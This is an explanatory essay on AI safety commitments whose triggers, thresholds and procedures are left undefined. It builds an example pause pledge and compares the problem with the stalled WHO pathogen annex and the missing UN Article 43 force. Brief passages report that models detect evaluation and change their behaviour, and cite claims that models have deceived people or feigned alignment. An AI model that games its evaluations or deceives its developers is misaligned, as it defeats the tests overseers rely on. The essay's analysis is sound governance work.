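# AI safety commitments whose triggers, thresholds and procedures are left to later rules: do they hold?

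## What is a commitment whose details are left for later?

An unfinished commitment is a pledge, policy, law or treaty that people adopt before deciding what triggers it, how to measure the trigger, what procedure applies or what happens to those who break it. AI safety has many of them. A company promises to hold back a model that proves too dangerous but puts off defining "too dangerous". A legislature gives an agency power over AI systems and leaves the agency to write the rules. Outside AI, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 whose central bargain, pathogen samples in return for vaccines and treatments, depends on an annex they had not yet written. Eighteen months later they were still negotiating it.

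The AI commitments mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and most are if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that matches capabilities with safeguards in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats if-then commitments as a key part of such frameworks.

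### The parts of a commitment

A commitment that people can carry out without further argument has ten parts.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that obliges or permits someone to act |
| Threshold | The measured level at which the trigger counts as met |
| Method of measurement | The test, and the conditions under which testers run it |
| Decision-maker | Who declares that the threshold has been reached |
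| Procedure | The steps between the test and the decision |
| Required action | What must then stop, start or change |
| Deadline | How soon |
| Default | What happens automatically if a missing detail, such as a rule or a test result, never arrives |
| Review | How the action ends, and how the terms may change |
| Sanction | What non-compliance costs |

### One promise, built up step by step

If a developer's chief executive announced, "We will pause if the model is too dangerous," no event could prove that the company had broken that commitment.

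The word "dangerous" covers everything from bad medical advice to a new weapon, so the developer first defines the trigger as a model that can guide a novice through making and releasing a biological weapon. The company and its critics can then no longer argue about which danger the promise concerned. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls such a capability a "tripwire", meaning that it could pose catastrophic risks and so needs strong and possibly costly safeguards.

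They can still argue about how much help is too much. Karnofsky suggests figures in the notes to his worked example. His novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and a "substantial chance" of success means, for instance, more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. The invented developer adopts his figures and sets the threshold for catastrophic damage at a thousand deaths. That number is arbitrary, and someone could defend a hundred or ten thousand, but writing it down in advance stops the company from choosing a threshold after it has seen the results.

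Nobody can run the test that this threshold implies, because volunteers would have to make and release a weapon. Karnofsky lists substitutes, from most to least expensive: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, and question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry, which were the most common kind when he wrote. Two of these tests can easily give conflicting results for the same model, and each side will then cite the result it prefers. So the developer specifies a method in which fifty novices attempt the laboratory tasks with the model and fifty attempt them with only search engines and textbooks.

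The developer has to decide how many of the fifty assisted novices must succeed for the model to fail the test. Suppose that everyone in the unassisted group fails and that the true success rate with the model's help is exactly 10 percent. With a cutoff of five, which is 10 percent of fifty, the model would still pass about 43 percent of the time. Lowering the cutoff to two reduces that to about 3 percent, but it also causes more false alarms. A model with a true rate of only 3 percent would now fail about 44 percent of the time. The developer chooses two, which leaves the kind of margin Karnofsky calls a "buffer". It also has to specify how hard the testers try, because a model can look weak when they prompt it badly or withhold tools from it.

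Someone must then declare that the cutoff has been reached. Under NVIDIA's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, engineering teams document the results at the lowest risk levels, a business unit leader must approve the risk assessment at the fourth level, and an independent committee must approve it at the fifth. The example given is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee, so "independent" need not mean outside the company. The invented developer goes further. It names an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or checks safeguards, and is bound by that evaluator's finding. The finding therefore settles the matter if the safety team reports a breach and the chief executive disagrees. The evaluator receives the same version that customers would get, and the company has five days to point out errors before the finding becomes final. Without this procedure,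 the company could reject an unwelcome result by calling the process unfair.

The word "pause" is also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework 25 percent on its criterion for halting development. Amazon promises several times not to deploy a model above its limits without adequate safeguards, but it does not commit to stop developing one. Some passages mention only public deployment, so it is unclear whether Amazon's own staff could keep using such a model. The invented developer therefore specifies that a pause stops customer access, access for all staff outside the safety team, and further training of the model. It also sets a 48-hour deadline, because without one a company could keep putting off the pause without breaking its commitment.

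The developer also has to decide whether the release goes ahead if the evaluator never reports, perhaps because the developer was slow to give it access. It decides that after sixty days without a report, the pause begins as if the model had failed. If the release could go ahead without a report, the developer would gain from delaying the evaluator and would tend to do so. Under this default, a long enough delay triggers the pause instead.

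A review determines how a pause ends. Here the developer uses a test that Karnofsky describes for safeguards, in which a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) tries and fails to get weapons advice from the model. The terms can change on ninety days' public notice, but never for a model already under test.

That leaves the sanction. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, sort the statements that govern behaviour into rules, norms and shared strategies, and *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a later discussion of their scheme, finds that the main thing separating a rule from a norm is an "or else". The same paper doubts that the line is clean, because people can nearly always assume some consequence even where nobody has written one down. For a company that consequence might be embarrassment. The invented developer prefers money and lodges $100 million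 with a trustee. The promise now reads:

> Before anyone else uses a new model, we will give it to the named evaluator. The evaluator will run the published laboratory tasks, which stand in for building a weapon able to kill a thousand people, with fifty novices who have the model and fifty who do not. If at least two more novices succeed with the model than without it, then within 48 hours of the final finding we will withdraw the model from customers and from all staff outside the safety team, and stop training it. If the evaluator has not reported within sixty days, we will do the same. The pause ends when the evaluator's red team has tried for thirty days to get weapons advice and failed. We will give ninety days' notice of any change to these terms, and no change will apply to a model already under test. If the evaluator certifies that we broke these terms, the trustee pays our deposit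 to a public health charity.

An outsider can check most of this by asking the evaluator for two numbers and seeing whether customers lost access, but it is harder to tell whether training really stopped. A one-sentence escape clause could also undo the whole commitment. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments may contain a clause that frees a developer if a rival that has made no such promise comes close to building a more capable model. This clause is also a trigger, and unless the commitment specifies how close the rival must be and who decides, the company can leave whenever it feels threatened.

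### Four legal forms, and who can change them

A voluntary pledge is a joint announcement by companies or governments of what they intend to do. Any signatory can reinterpret it or withdraw without anyone's consent. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies pledged to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They made this pledge before setting the thresholds. The White House accord of September 2026 is also a voluntary pledge.

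A company's leadership can rewrite its own policies, including safety frameworks, at any time unless a law or contract prevents it. Early frameworks were explicitly provisional. When Karnofsky surveyed them in September 2024, OpenAI had labeled its framework "Beta" and Anthropic had committed to defining further safety levels later.

A legislature must vote to pass a statute and normally must vote again to amend it. Many statutes contain enabling powers, which let a minister or agency make rules later but don't require it to. The binding rules made under these powers are called secondary legislation, and the minister or agency can usually change them without a new statute, subject to any consultation or parliamentary check the statute requires. The statute, which is hard to change, may therefore say very little and leave the substance to rules that are easy to change or do not exist. For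 example, a shutdown bill could empower a minister to issue emergency orders (instructions to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system at once) but leave the definition of "emergency" to regulations that nobody has to write.

A treaty with a later annex needs the most people to agree. Under the Pandemic Agreement that WHO (2025) adopted, any party may propose an amendment at six months' notice. The parties seek consensus and may decide by a three-quarters vote only as a last resort. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, and only once two-thirds of the parties have done so. The parties can choose a simpler procedure for technical or procedural annexes, which then bind every state that does not object within six months. Before any of this can happen, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, must adopt the pathogen annex. Until then no state may sign the agreement, which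 needs sixty ratifications to enter into force.

You cannot tell from a commitment's legal form how complete it is. Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, compare international arrangements on three separate dimensions: obligation (whether the commitment is legally binding), precision (whether it defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether a third party has authority under it). A treaty can be legally binding but barely define the conduct it requires, while a company policy can define conduct precisely without being legally binding. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call arrangements "hard" only if they are strong on all three dimensions, and observe that governments and firms often prefer softer ones.

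### Postponed details, deliberate discretion and vagueness

Open wording is no proof that anything is missing. The Pandemic Agreement contains three kinds of it, and they call for different remedies.

The agreement's drafters openly postponed some details. Such details are easy to recognise because the text identifies what is missing and which instrument will supply it. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers must aim to make 20 percent of their vaccine production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation, but a footnote leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. The annex must also define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Delegates were still discussing that definition in September 2026, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the campaign group Third World Network.

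Discretion is different, because the drafters want someone to judge. A "pandemic emergency" in the agreement is an outbreak that, among other things, has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so, and that exceeds or may well exceed what health systems can handle. No annex will turn this into a case count, and the International Health Regulations already provide a procedure for declaring such an emergency. Lawyers call wording like this a standard ("drive safely"), which leaves the content to be judged afterwards, whereas a rule ("50 km/h") fixes it in advance. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that high precision can be a sign of low delegation, because the more exactly states write a text, the less they leave for anyone else to decide. Imprecise wording may therefore serve the drafters' purpose, provided that someone has the authority to decide and can use it today.

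Vague commitments cause trouble when the vagueness hides a disagreement. Article 12 of the WHO's pandemic pact puts access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits on an "equal footing", and every government could accept those words. The Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that richer countries want samples and genetic data to move fast and have resisted making the companies that use them sign enforceable contracts. Poorer countries reply that they would be handing over their data with no guarantee of vaccines in return. More drafting time does not help much, because the two sides never agreed on what they were drafting.

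A single document can combine discretion with postponed detail. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind let itself choose safeguards case by case, which is discretion. It also announced that a later version would match safeguards to particular capabilities, which makes the same gap a postponed detail.

### Stall, erode and lapse

An unfinished commitment stalls when the missing detail never arrives. Since a late rule may still come, the practical sign of a stall is a missed deadline replaced by a new one. By that measure the pathogen annex has stalled so far, though it may still be finished. It was due in May 2026. That month, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026), member states extended the talks and aimed for May 2027 or a special session before the end of 2026. In November a ninth round ended without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to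 finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. Negotiators reported "significant progress", and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds between January and March.

A commitment erodes when its details turn out weaker than the promise implied, or when its makers rewrite the promise. Erosion can look like a minor edit. If the invented developer raised its cutoff from two successes to five, only one digit would change, but the chance that a model at the 10 percent danger level fails to trigger the pause would rise from about 3 percent to about 43 percent. Better evidence can justify a looser threshold, so not every revision is erosion. The test is whether facts that would once have forced a pause still do and, if not, whether the company has shown why.

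A commitment lapses when its condition is met and nobody acts. *retroactive if then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists promises that someone could have made in 2020, such as to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post claims that models have since done or "nearly-done" everything on its list, and calls for the pause. Nobody broke these promises, because nobody made them in 2020. A threshold is also meant to settle whether "nearly" doing something counts.

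A delay can also hide a failure to do what was agreed. The resolution that adopted the pandemic agreement only urges states to take measures "on a voluntary basis" if a pandemic emergency begins before the agreement is in force. A government that kept its vaccines to itself during such an emergency would not breach the agreement.

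## Why are details left open, and how does a commitment then stall?

Drafters sometimes leave a threshold blank because nobody yet knows the right number. The hypothetical developer's cutoff of two novices in fifty rests on guesses about how a laboratory task compares with building a real weapon. A year of trials might show that those guesses were wrong, and a company that had waited to set its cutoff could then choose a better one.

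Whether it is better to wait before setting a threshold depends partly on how likely someone is to set it later. Suppose that a threshold chosen today has an even chance of being wrong, and that a wrong one does 8 units of harm through needless pauses or dangerous releases. The expected harm of deciding now is 4. Waiting a year would reveal the right threshold, but the year without protection would do 3 units of harm, so waiting is better if someone then sets the threshold. If nobody ever does, the harm is 10, and a one-in-five chance of that raises the expected harm of waiting to 4.4. On these invented figures, a drafter should decide today if the chance that nobody ever sets the threshold is greater than one in seven. Anyone arguing for waiting should estimate that chance as well as what another year of research would teach.

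### Rules, standards and how often people use them

Cost is another reason to leave details until later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, whose content is worked out afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create than standards, because someone has to gather the information and settle the content before anyone acts. But people who want to follow a standard have to work out what it requires, and a court or regulator has to do similar work when it judges what they did.

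How often a law is used determines which of these costs matters more. Use includes every decision people make with the law in mind, whether or not a dispute follows. If a rule costs $100 more to write than a standard and saves $5 each time someone applies it, the rule pays for itself after twenty uses. Millions of drivers consult a speed limit every day, so a legislature should set a specific number. For a situation that may come up once in a decade, a standard saves writing detailed instructions that nobody may ever need.

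Some parts of an AI safety commitment are used much more often than others. A developer may test each major model several times during training and again before release, which favours a rule for the threshold and the method of measurement. A government might issue an emergency order once in ten years, in circumstances that nobody foresaw, which favours a standard for what counts as an emergency. The rarity of emergencies is a reason to keep their definition open, but not to leave out who decides, since naming an official takes almost no effort.

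When the possible harm is very large, a rule can be worth writing in advance even if it will rarely apply. A rule that costs 100 to write and has only a 1 percent chance of ever mattering is still worth writing if it would prevent a loss of more than 10,000. A court that decides years later what "adequate safeguards" meant can award damages, but it can't undo the release of a weapon. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard that gets its content only after they act, if it is easier for them to find out how the rule applies to them.

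A standard can also become more precise with use, because each court decision clarifies what it requires. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats precedent as part of how legal commands evolve. But rare events produce few decisions, so a standard for AI emergencies could stay about as open as it was when adopted.

People often object that rules are crude, which is a reason to write more detailed ones. It is a reason to leave a threshold open only if the extra detail would be too burdensome or nobody knows what to write. Kaplow separates how detailed a rule is from when its content is decided. The invented developer's test, for example, would miss a model that gives little help to novices but a great deal to trained biologists, but a drafter can add a second test for biologists and still fix both tests in advance.

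Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards also assumes that someone will eventually decide what the standard requires. If a commitment leaves its details open and names no one to settle them, it lacks the advance guidance a rule would give, and nobody is assigned to judge conduct afterwards, as would happen under a standard.

### Thresholds that people or models can game

A developer could game a fixed cutoff by training a model until it scores just below it, or by rerunning a noisy test until the model passes. The model may also distort the result, because recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes. Rost argues that full access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training logs doesn't solve this problem.

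Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, from criminal sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Disclosure can restore oversight where the obstacle is trade secrecy, as with the sentencing software, but Rost argues that it stops working where a system can game its own evaluation. The evidence for a general pattern is weak because Rost assigned all the ratings alone and, as Rost acknowledges, the six cases can't separate the effect of more capable models from that of weaker institutions.

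The risk that tests will be gamed is a good reason to revise them and keep their questions secret, but a weaker reason to leave the threshold vague. Whoever later judges whether a model was "too dangerous" will probably rely on similar tests, so a model that hides its abilities can mislead them too. A vague threshold also lets the developer escape its commitment by disputing what the promise meant, as well as what the test showed.

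Medical device regulation offers a middle course, in which manufacturers have room to update their products but a regulator already has power over them. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for how an AI device may change after it goes on sale. The agency also reviews devices before marketing and can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. However, Rost notes that most of the devices are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess, and that the agency had not authorised any that use generative AI.

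### Agreement now, argument later

Some drafters know what they want to write but expect to lose the vote if they write it. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, developed a theory of policy choice for this problem. A policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examined ten pieces of environmental legislation to see how devices such as phasing in implementation, coupling with other legislation and manipulating uncertainty could spread the benefits and costs.

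The same reasoning can favour an unfinished commitment. Suppose a precise shutdown law would do 10 units of good but has a 30 percent chance of passing, giving it an expected value of 3. A vague version with an 80 percent chance of passing is the better choice if it would do more than 3.75 units of good once passed. Its supporters would be wrong to assume it will do the full 10, because the missing threshold may never be set.

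Leaving a threshold open also keeps companies from seeing whether it would restrict them. Ten companies might all sign a promise to pause above an "intolerable" level of risk. If the promise gave a number, two of them might see that their next model would exceed it and refuse to sign. Omitting the number secures all ten signatures by postponing the dispute with those two.

Leaving details to others also shifts blame. A legislature that sets a threshold will face complaints if a popular product disappears from the market, and worse ones if a permitted product causes a disaster. If an agency sets the threshold, legislators can criticise the agency in either case. A minister who announces a law, or a chief executive who announces a pledge, can get credit early and may have left the job before anyone needs the missing rule. Politicians sometimes go further and settle a controversy with a measure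 they know will be ineffective.

Drafters can use the same wording whether they are delaying cynically or sincerely, so it is rarely possible to tell their motive from the text alone. Their later actions are better evidence, because people who want the rule will usually hire someone to write it and set a deadline.

### What happens when people disagree about an unclear policy

In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), the political scientist Matland used ambiguity and conflict to explain what happens to a policy after it is adopted. Researchers had split into two schools. "Top-down" writers started from the central authority's goals and asked what prevented officials from achieving them, while "bottom-up" writers started with the people who carry out the work. Matland tried to reconcile the schools by identifying four conditions under which implementation takes place.

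| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | **Administrative implementation.** People agree on the goal and know how to reach it. Results depend mainly on resources. | **Political implementation.** People know what the policy requires, but some oppose it. Results depend on power. |
| High ambiguity | **Experimental implementation.** Few people object, but the goal or the method is unclear. Results vary with local conditions, and people learn by trying. | **Symbolic implementation.** People disagree about what an unclear policy should mean. Results depend on the strength of local coalitions. |

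Each condition calls for a different response. An administrative problem may need only money and staff, whereas political implementation needs someone with enough authority to overcome resistance. In the experimental case, leaving details open is useful if people record what they try and compare results. More research won't finish a symbolic policy, because knowing better how to measure a threshold doesn't settle a dispute over whether to have one. The web note *Symbolic implementation* quotes Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, who observe that ambiguity gives those who put a law into practice room to interpret it. When conflict is also high, the outcome depends on which local coalition is strongest. For a company's safety policy, those coalitions might be the safety team and the product team.

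The pandemic pathogen annex fits the symbolic cell well, since it combines missing definitions with the dispute between richer and poorer countries.

Experiments also suit some fields better than others. *Ambiguity and conflict in policy implementation* applies Matland's model to England's New Care Models Vanguard programme, a health reform in which local approaches were in tension with centrally determined solutions. If one district organises care badly, others can learn from it while most of the harm stays local. With frontier models, one careless developer could cause harm far beyond its own customers, so letting each company try its own threshold is riskier.

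Low conflict may also be temporary. People can agree on an unclear promise because nobody has yet worked out who will bear the burden, and the dispute then starts when someone proposes a specific number. Hill and Hupe (2002), in *Implementing Public Policy*, describe an older hypothesis by Van Meter and Van Horn that implementation is most successful when it requires only marginal change and people agree on the goal. Strong agreement can make large changes possible, as in wartime. Stopping the release of a frontier model is a large change for its developer, so broad support for "safety" may not be enough to make it happen.

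### Why the missing detail gets harder to supply

Public attention often fades before the technical work is done. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes punctuated-equilibrium theory, an attempt to explain why policy changes little for long periods and then changes a great deal. Issues rise and fall on the public agenda. When public discussion reinforces an existing policy, more than modest change is difficult, but when people fundamentally question the policy, major reversals become possible. Governments and companies may make a pledge while attention is high and leave the threshold to be set later, when attention has faded and fewer people will notice a missed deadline.

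Attention can return to a stalled rule, which may then move quickly. In AI safety, though, attention could return because of the accident that the rule was meant to prevent.

A determined person can keep working through the quiet period. Hill and Hupe retell the case of Frank Lanterman, a Californian politician whom Eugene Bardach praised in *The Implementation Game* (1977). Lanterman promoted mental health reform and, after the law passed, involved himself in its implementation day to day and worked to remove practical obstacles. But a commitment that depends on one such person is fragile, because that person may retire or lose their seat.

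The cost of pausing also becomes easier to see. When the invented developer makes its promise, it might put the chance of ever having to pause at 5 percent. If a pause costs 10, the expected cost is 0.5. On the day a model fails, the cost is the full 10, twenty times as much, even if the developer's original estimate of the risk was accurate. That cost also falls on particular people. The sales team may have signed contracts, and investors may have priced in the launch.

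A similar change occurs when an agency starts writing a postponed rule. Companies now know which draft would hurt them, and they have staff who can answer every consultation. They have information the agency needs, including internal test results and the cost of a pause, and they have a reason to overstate that cost. Members of the public may have more at stake in total, but each has little reason to spend a week on the definition of a threshold. The companies can therefore have more influence over the rule than they had over the statute. They don't always want a weaker rule, since a large developer might favour an expensive test that its smaller rivals can't afford.

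Officials can also change what a policy does by how they interpret it. Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins (2004) studied laws that American voters pass directly. One of their cases is California's Proposition 63, which made English the state's official language. When San Francisco kept printing election materials in three languages, a leading supporter objected. The state's attorney general, John Van de Kamp, replied that the text required official publications to be available in English but didn't require them to be only in English, even if its supporters had wanted that.

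The study also includes a mathematical model of how officials respond after a vote. Gerber and colleagues prove that under "normal conditions" the effect of a successful initiative depends on officials' own preferences rather than on its content. Full compliance is possible for certain kinds of initiative but difficult or impossible for the rest. The proof depends on its assumptions, and voters are unusually poor supervisors because they can't summon an official to a hearing, as a legislature can if it remains interested. Courts also have trouble getting officials to comply. Southern states used the US Supreme Court's phrase "with all deliberate speed" to justify delays in desegregating their schools.

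### Why a sincere promise can become a bad bargain

A commitment can fail even if nobody loses interest or lobbies against it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed that the best plan today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if the planner's goals haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

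In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams and levees. But if people build anyway, protecting the houses becomes better than letting them flood. The builders foresee this and ignore the announcement, even though the government meant it.

A threat to shut down AI systems could fail in the same way. Once hospitals and banks depend on a system, an emergency shutdown order would disrupt their work, and a government may tolerate a risk that it would not have accepted before the system's release. A developer that expects this has a reason to get its product widely used quickly.

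The problem also applies to a company's own promises. A pledge to pause if a model fails a test may help a developer attract staff or persuade lawmakers that they don't need a stricter law. By the time a model fails, the company has already had much of that benefit but has yet to bear most of the burden of keeping the promise. The company may fear that breaking it would make people trust its next promise less, but that would happen only if people could tell it had broken this one.

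Suppose a model really is too dangerous to release under a company's commitment. Pausing would cost the company 10, and a proven breach would cost it 20, including any damage to its reputation. The two cases below differ only in how clear the threshold is.

| | Clear threshold | Vague threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pausing | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a proven breach | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of proving a breach | 0.9 | 0.2 |
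| Expected sanction | 18 | 4 |
| Cheaper choice | Pause | Release |

The written sanction is the same in both columns, but only the clear threshold deters a company that considers just these costs. With these figures, the sanction deters such a company only if the probability of proving a breach exceeds one half.

The vague promise may still have been sincere. If the company originally expected to lose only 3 by pausing, an expected sanction of 4 would have been enough to make it keep its promise. If the loss later rises above 4, perhaps because a rival is about to release a similar model, the sanction is no longer enough, even though the promise's text and the danger are unchanged.

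Under the vague threshold, a sanction large enough to stop dangerous releases may also stop safe ones. Any sanction above 50 would make pausing the cheaper choice, because a fifth of 50 is 10, the cost of pausing. But a vague text also makes it hard for a court to recognise a company that has done nothing wrong. Suppose that a company that releases a safe model has a 0.18 chance of being wrongly held in breach. A sanction above about 56 would then make it pause safe models as well, so only a sanction between 50 and 56 would stop dangerous releases and permit safe ones. If a clear threshold reduces the chance of a wrongful finding to 0.05, any sanction between about 11 and 200 will do both, which leaves much more room for error in setting it.

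The figure of 0.9 depends on somebody testing the model and being able to report the result. A precise threshold is little use if the company controls the only test and keeps it secret. Kydland and Prescott favoured simple, easily understood rules partly because people can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also wanted these rules to be slow to change except in an emergency. A rule that is hard to weaken may also be hard to correct, so it is a separate question which drafting techniques could achieve these aims in an AI commitment.

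### Can seventy approvals stop a policy that nobody opposes?

Some policies stall without serious opposition. In the 1960s the US Economic Development Administration agreed to fund an aircraft hangar and terminal in Oakland, California. A private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a review essay on the case, the money was available, local participants seemed to support the project and there appeared to be little conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened.

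In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky traced the failure to ordinary causes. Participants had to obtain many approvals and then keep to their agreements. They calculated that if a project needs 70 independent approvals, each with a 95 percent chance, the chance of obtaining all of them is about 3 percent (0.95^70). The chance falls below 50 percent after 14 approvals. Even at 99 percent per approval, the chance of obtaining all 70 is about 49 percent.

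The calculation shows how many small risks can add up to a large one, but it assumes each participant is asked only once. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people can ask again. If a second attempt has the same independent 95 percent chance, an approval fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. The chance of obtaining all 70 approvals then rises from about 3 percent to about 84 percent, and a third attempt would raise it to 99 percent.

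Bowen also suggested packaging approvals together. If the project's managers combined the 70 approvals into seven packages, each with a 95 percent chance of approval, the project would have about a 70 percent chance of success without any retries. They could also drop a troublesome part of the project, or use each agreement to make the next more likely. Hill and Hupe stress another of her points, that participants usually deal with each other more than once. An official who blocks a project today may need a favour next month, which makes cooperation more likely than multiplying the separate chances would imply.

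Asking again helps much less when a refusal reflects a settled objection. Suppose half of the 5 percent who refuse at first will never change their minds, and the others have a 95 percent chance of agreeing when asked again. Each approval then has about a 97.4 percent chance, and the chance of obtaining all 70 is about 16 percent. Repeated requests work well when the delay comes from lost paperwork or full diaries, but nine rounds of talks on the pathogen annex had not produced a final text.

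Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the model's probability estimates and concluded that the model fitted only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on each other, whereas the original calculation treats their decisions as independent. The 3 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for any real policy, but it is still a useful warning against adding unnecessary approvals.

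For many AI commitments, the number of approvals needed may not be the main obstacle. A company's decision to pause might need only five people to agree. If each were 95 percent likely to agree, all five would agree about 77 percent of the time at the first attempt, and 99 percent of the time if each could reconsider once. If the pause still doesn't happen, a more likely explanation is that someone with the power to refuse has decided that the drawbacks of pausing are too great.

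## What happened to emergency powers and safeguards agreed this way in other fields?

In 1945 the founders of the United Nations promised its Security Council a military force but put off deciding which troops would be in it, and governments never agreed on that. Governments have since adopted a refugee scheme, a financial reform, a law on pornography sites and a pandemic treaty, each without an essential part. In each case, the missing part came years late, came only in part or has yet to come. A treaty on the ozone layer also left out limits, but governments agreed on them within thirty months.

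These six cases, five troubled and one successful, don't show how often commitments stall. Most are well known because they went wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the commitments that governments adopted unfinished and then quietly completed. Even if only fifty in a thousand unfinished commitments had stalled, anyone choosing from the famous ones would still see mostly failures. The cases are still useful for checking whether the usual explanations for stalling fit what people did.

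### Article 43 and the missing UN force

The League of Nations relied on individual member states to enforce its decisions, and the UN's founders wanted the Security Council to have troops of its own to call on. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Council "on its call". Under Article 45, members must also keep air-force units ready for urgent action.

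All of this depended on special agreements between the Council and the members, which would set the number and type of forces, how ready they had to be and roughly where they would be based. The drafters set no date beyond "as soon as possible". As a stopgap, Article 106 had the five permanent members of the Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) consult on joint action until the agreements came into force. But both the stopgap and the special agreements needed those five to agree.

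The Council promptly began work on Article 43. In February 1946 it told its Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, to study the article, and a year later it asked the committee to recommend basic principles by 30 April 1947. The committee reported on that date. Its members agreed unanimously on 25 of 41 draft articles (Levin, 2024, *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*).

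The permanent members disagreed over what each should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted all five to provide forces equal in strength and composition. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one state might send more ships and another more infantry. Soviet delegates said that unequal forces would give some states an advantage, while the United States argued that insisting on equality would make it harder to get contributions from countries with small armies. According to the United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of practice, the Council provisionally adopted the report's agreed articles, failed to agree on the permanent members' contributions and never reached the other disputed articles. Its discussion ended on 15 July 1947. A later United Nations record notes that the item stayed on the Council's list of pending matters until 1997, when the Council deleted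 it without having concluded a single agreement.

The 25 articles agreed, out of 41, were mostly the easy ones, such as that the force should serve the purposes of the Charter. The Soviet delegation accepted the articles on the force's overall strength only on condition that the others accepted equality. Counting agreed clauses can therefore overstate progress on an unfinished text.

The Cold War, the usual explanation, doesn't account for what happened in the 1990s. Russia became the permanent member keenest on Article 43, and the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, recommended opening negotiations. This time the United States and the United Kingdom hesitated, and the Council did nothing. Levin cites the historian Jonathan Soffer's explanation that states didn't want to give up control of their armed forces. That reluctance could have existed in both periods, whichever side favoured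 the idea. In Matland's terms for policy implementation, conflict was high from the start, and better drafting would not have removed it.

The Council instead authorises the use of force and invites willing states to supply the forces, relying on Charter powers that don't depend on Article 43. Levin counts three such operations that imposed the Council's decisions by force, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. In 2023 the Council also authorised willing states to deploy a security mission to Haiti. Peacekeeping missions, which usually have the consent of the parties to a conflict, also rely on voluntary contributions.

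The Council can still act without the agreements, but the substitute differs from the original plan. The Council has to find troops for each mission and can't compel anyone to send them. States that lead a coalition keep command of it. Under Article 44, a country outside the Council could have taken part in decisions about the use of its own troops, whereas today's volunteers have no vote unless they hold a seat. In July 2024, none of the seven largest contributors to peacekeeping held one. The missing agreements also led to disputes over money. In the 1960s, according to another United Nations record, several members claimed that the costs of operations in the Middle East and the Congo were not ordinary UN expenses and should be covered by Article 43 agreements, which did not exist.

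A substitute that works well enough may also reduce the pressure to supply the missing detail. States able to lead a coalition can get the Council's authority without promising troops in advance, so they have little reason to reopen the matter. The Military Staff Committee still meets at least once a fortnight, and met 33 times in 2023, but it has never formally helped the Council to command a force.

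### The EU's "mass influx"

During the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, including the conflict in Kosovo, European countries took in refugees under national schemes that offered different rights and lengths of stay. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/55/EC* (2001), usually called the Temporary Protection Directive, was meant to give the EU a common response. Once activated, it entitles a whole group of displaced people to a residence permit, work, housing, medical care and schooling before officials decide each person's asylum claim.

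The trigger is a "mass influx", which the directive defines as the arrival of "a large number of displaced persons" from a specific country or area, without giving a figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to propose activation. The member states' ministers then decide in the Council by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, according to ICMPD, a migration policy organisation. The directive also leaves open how to share out the people who arrive. Governments receive them "in a spirit of Community solidarity" and state for themselves how many they can take. Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) describe the decision to use the directive as essentially political.

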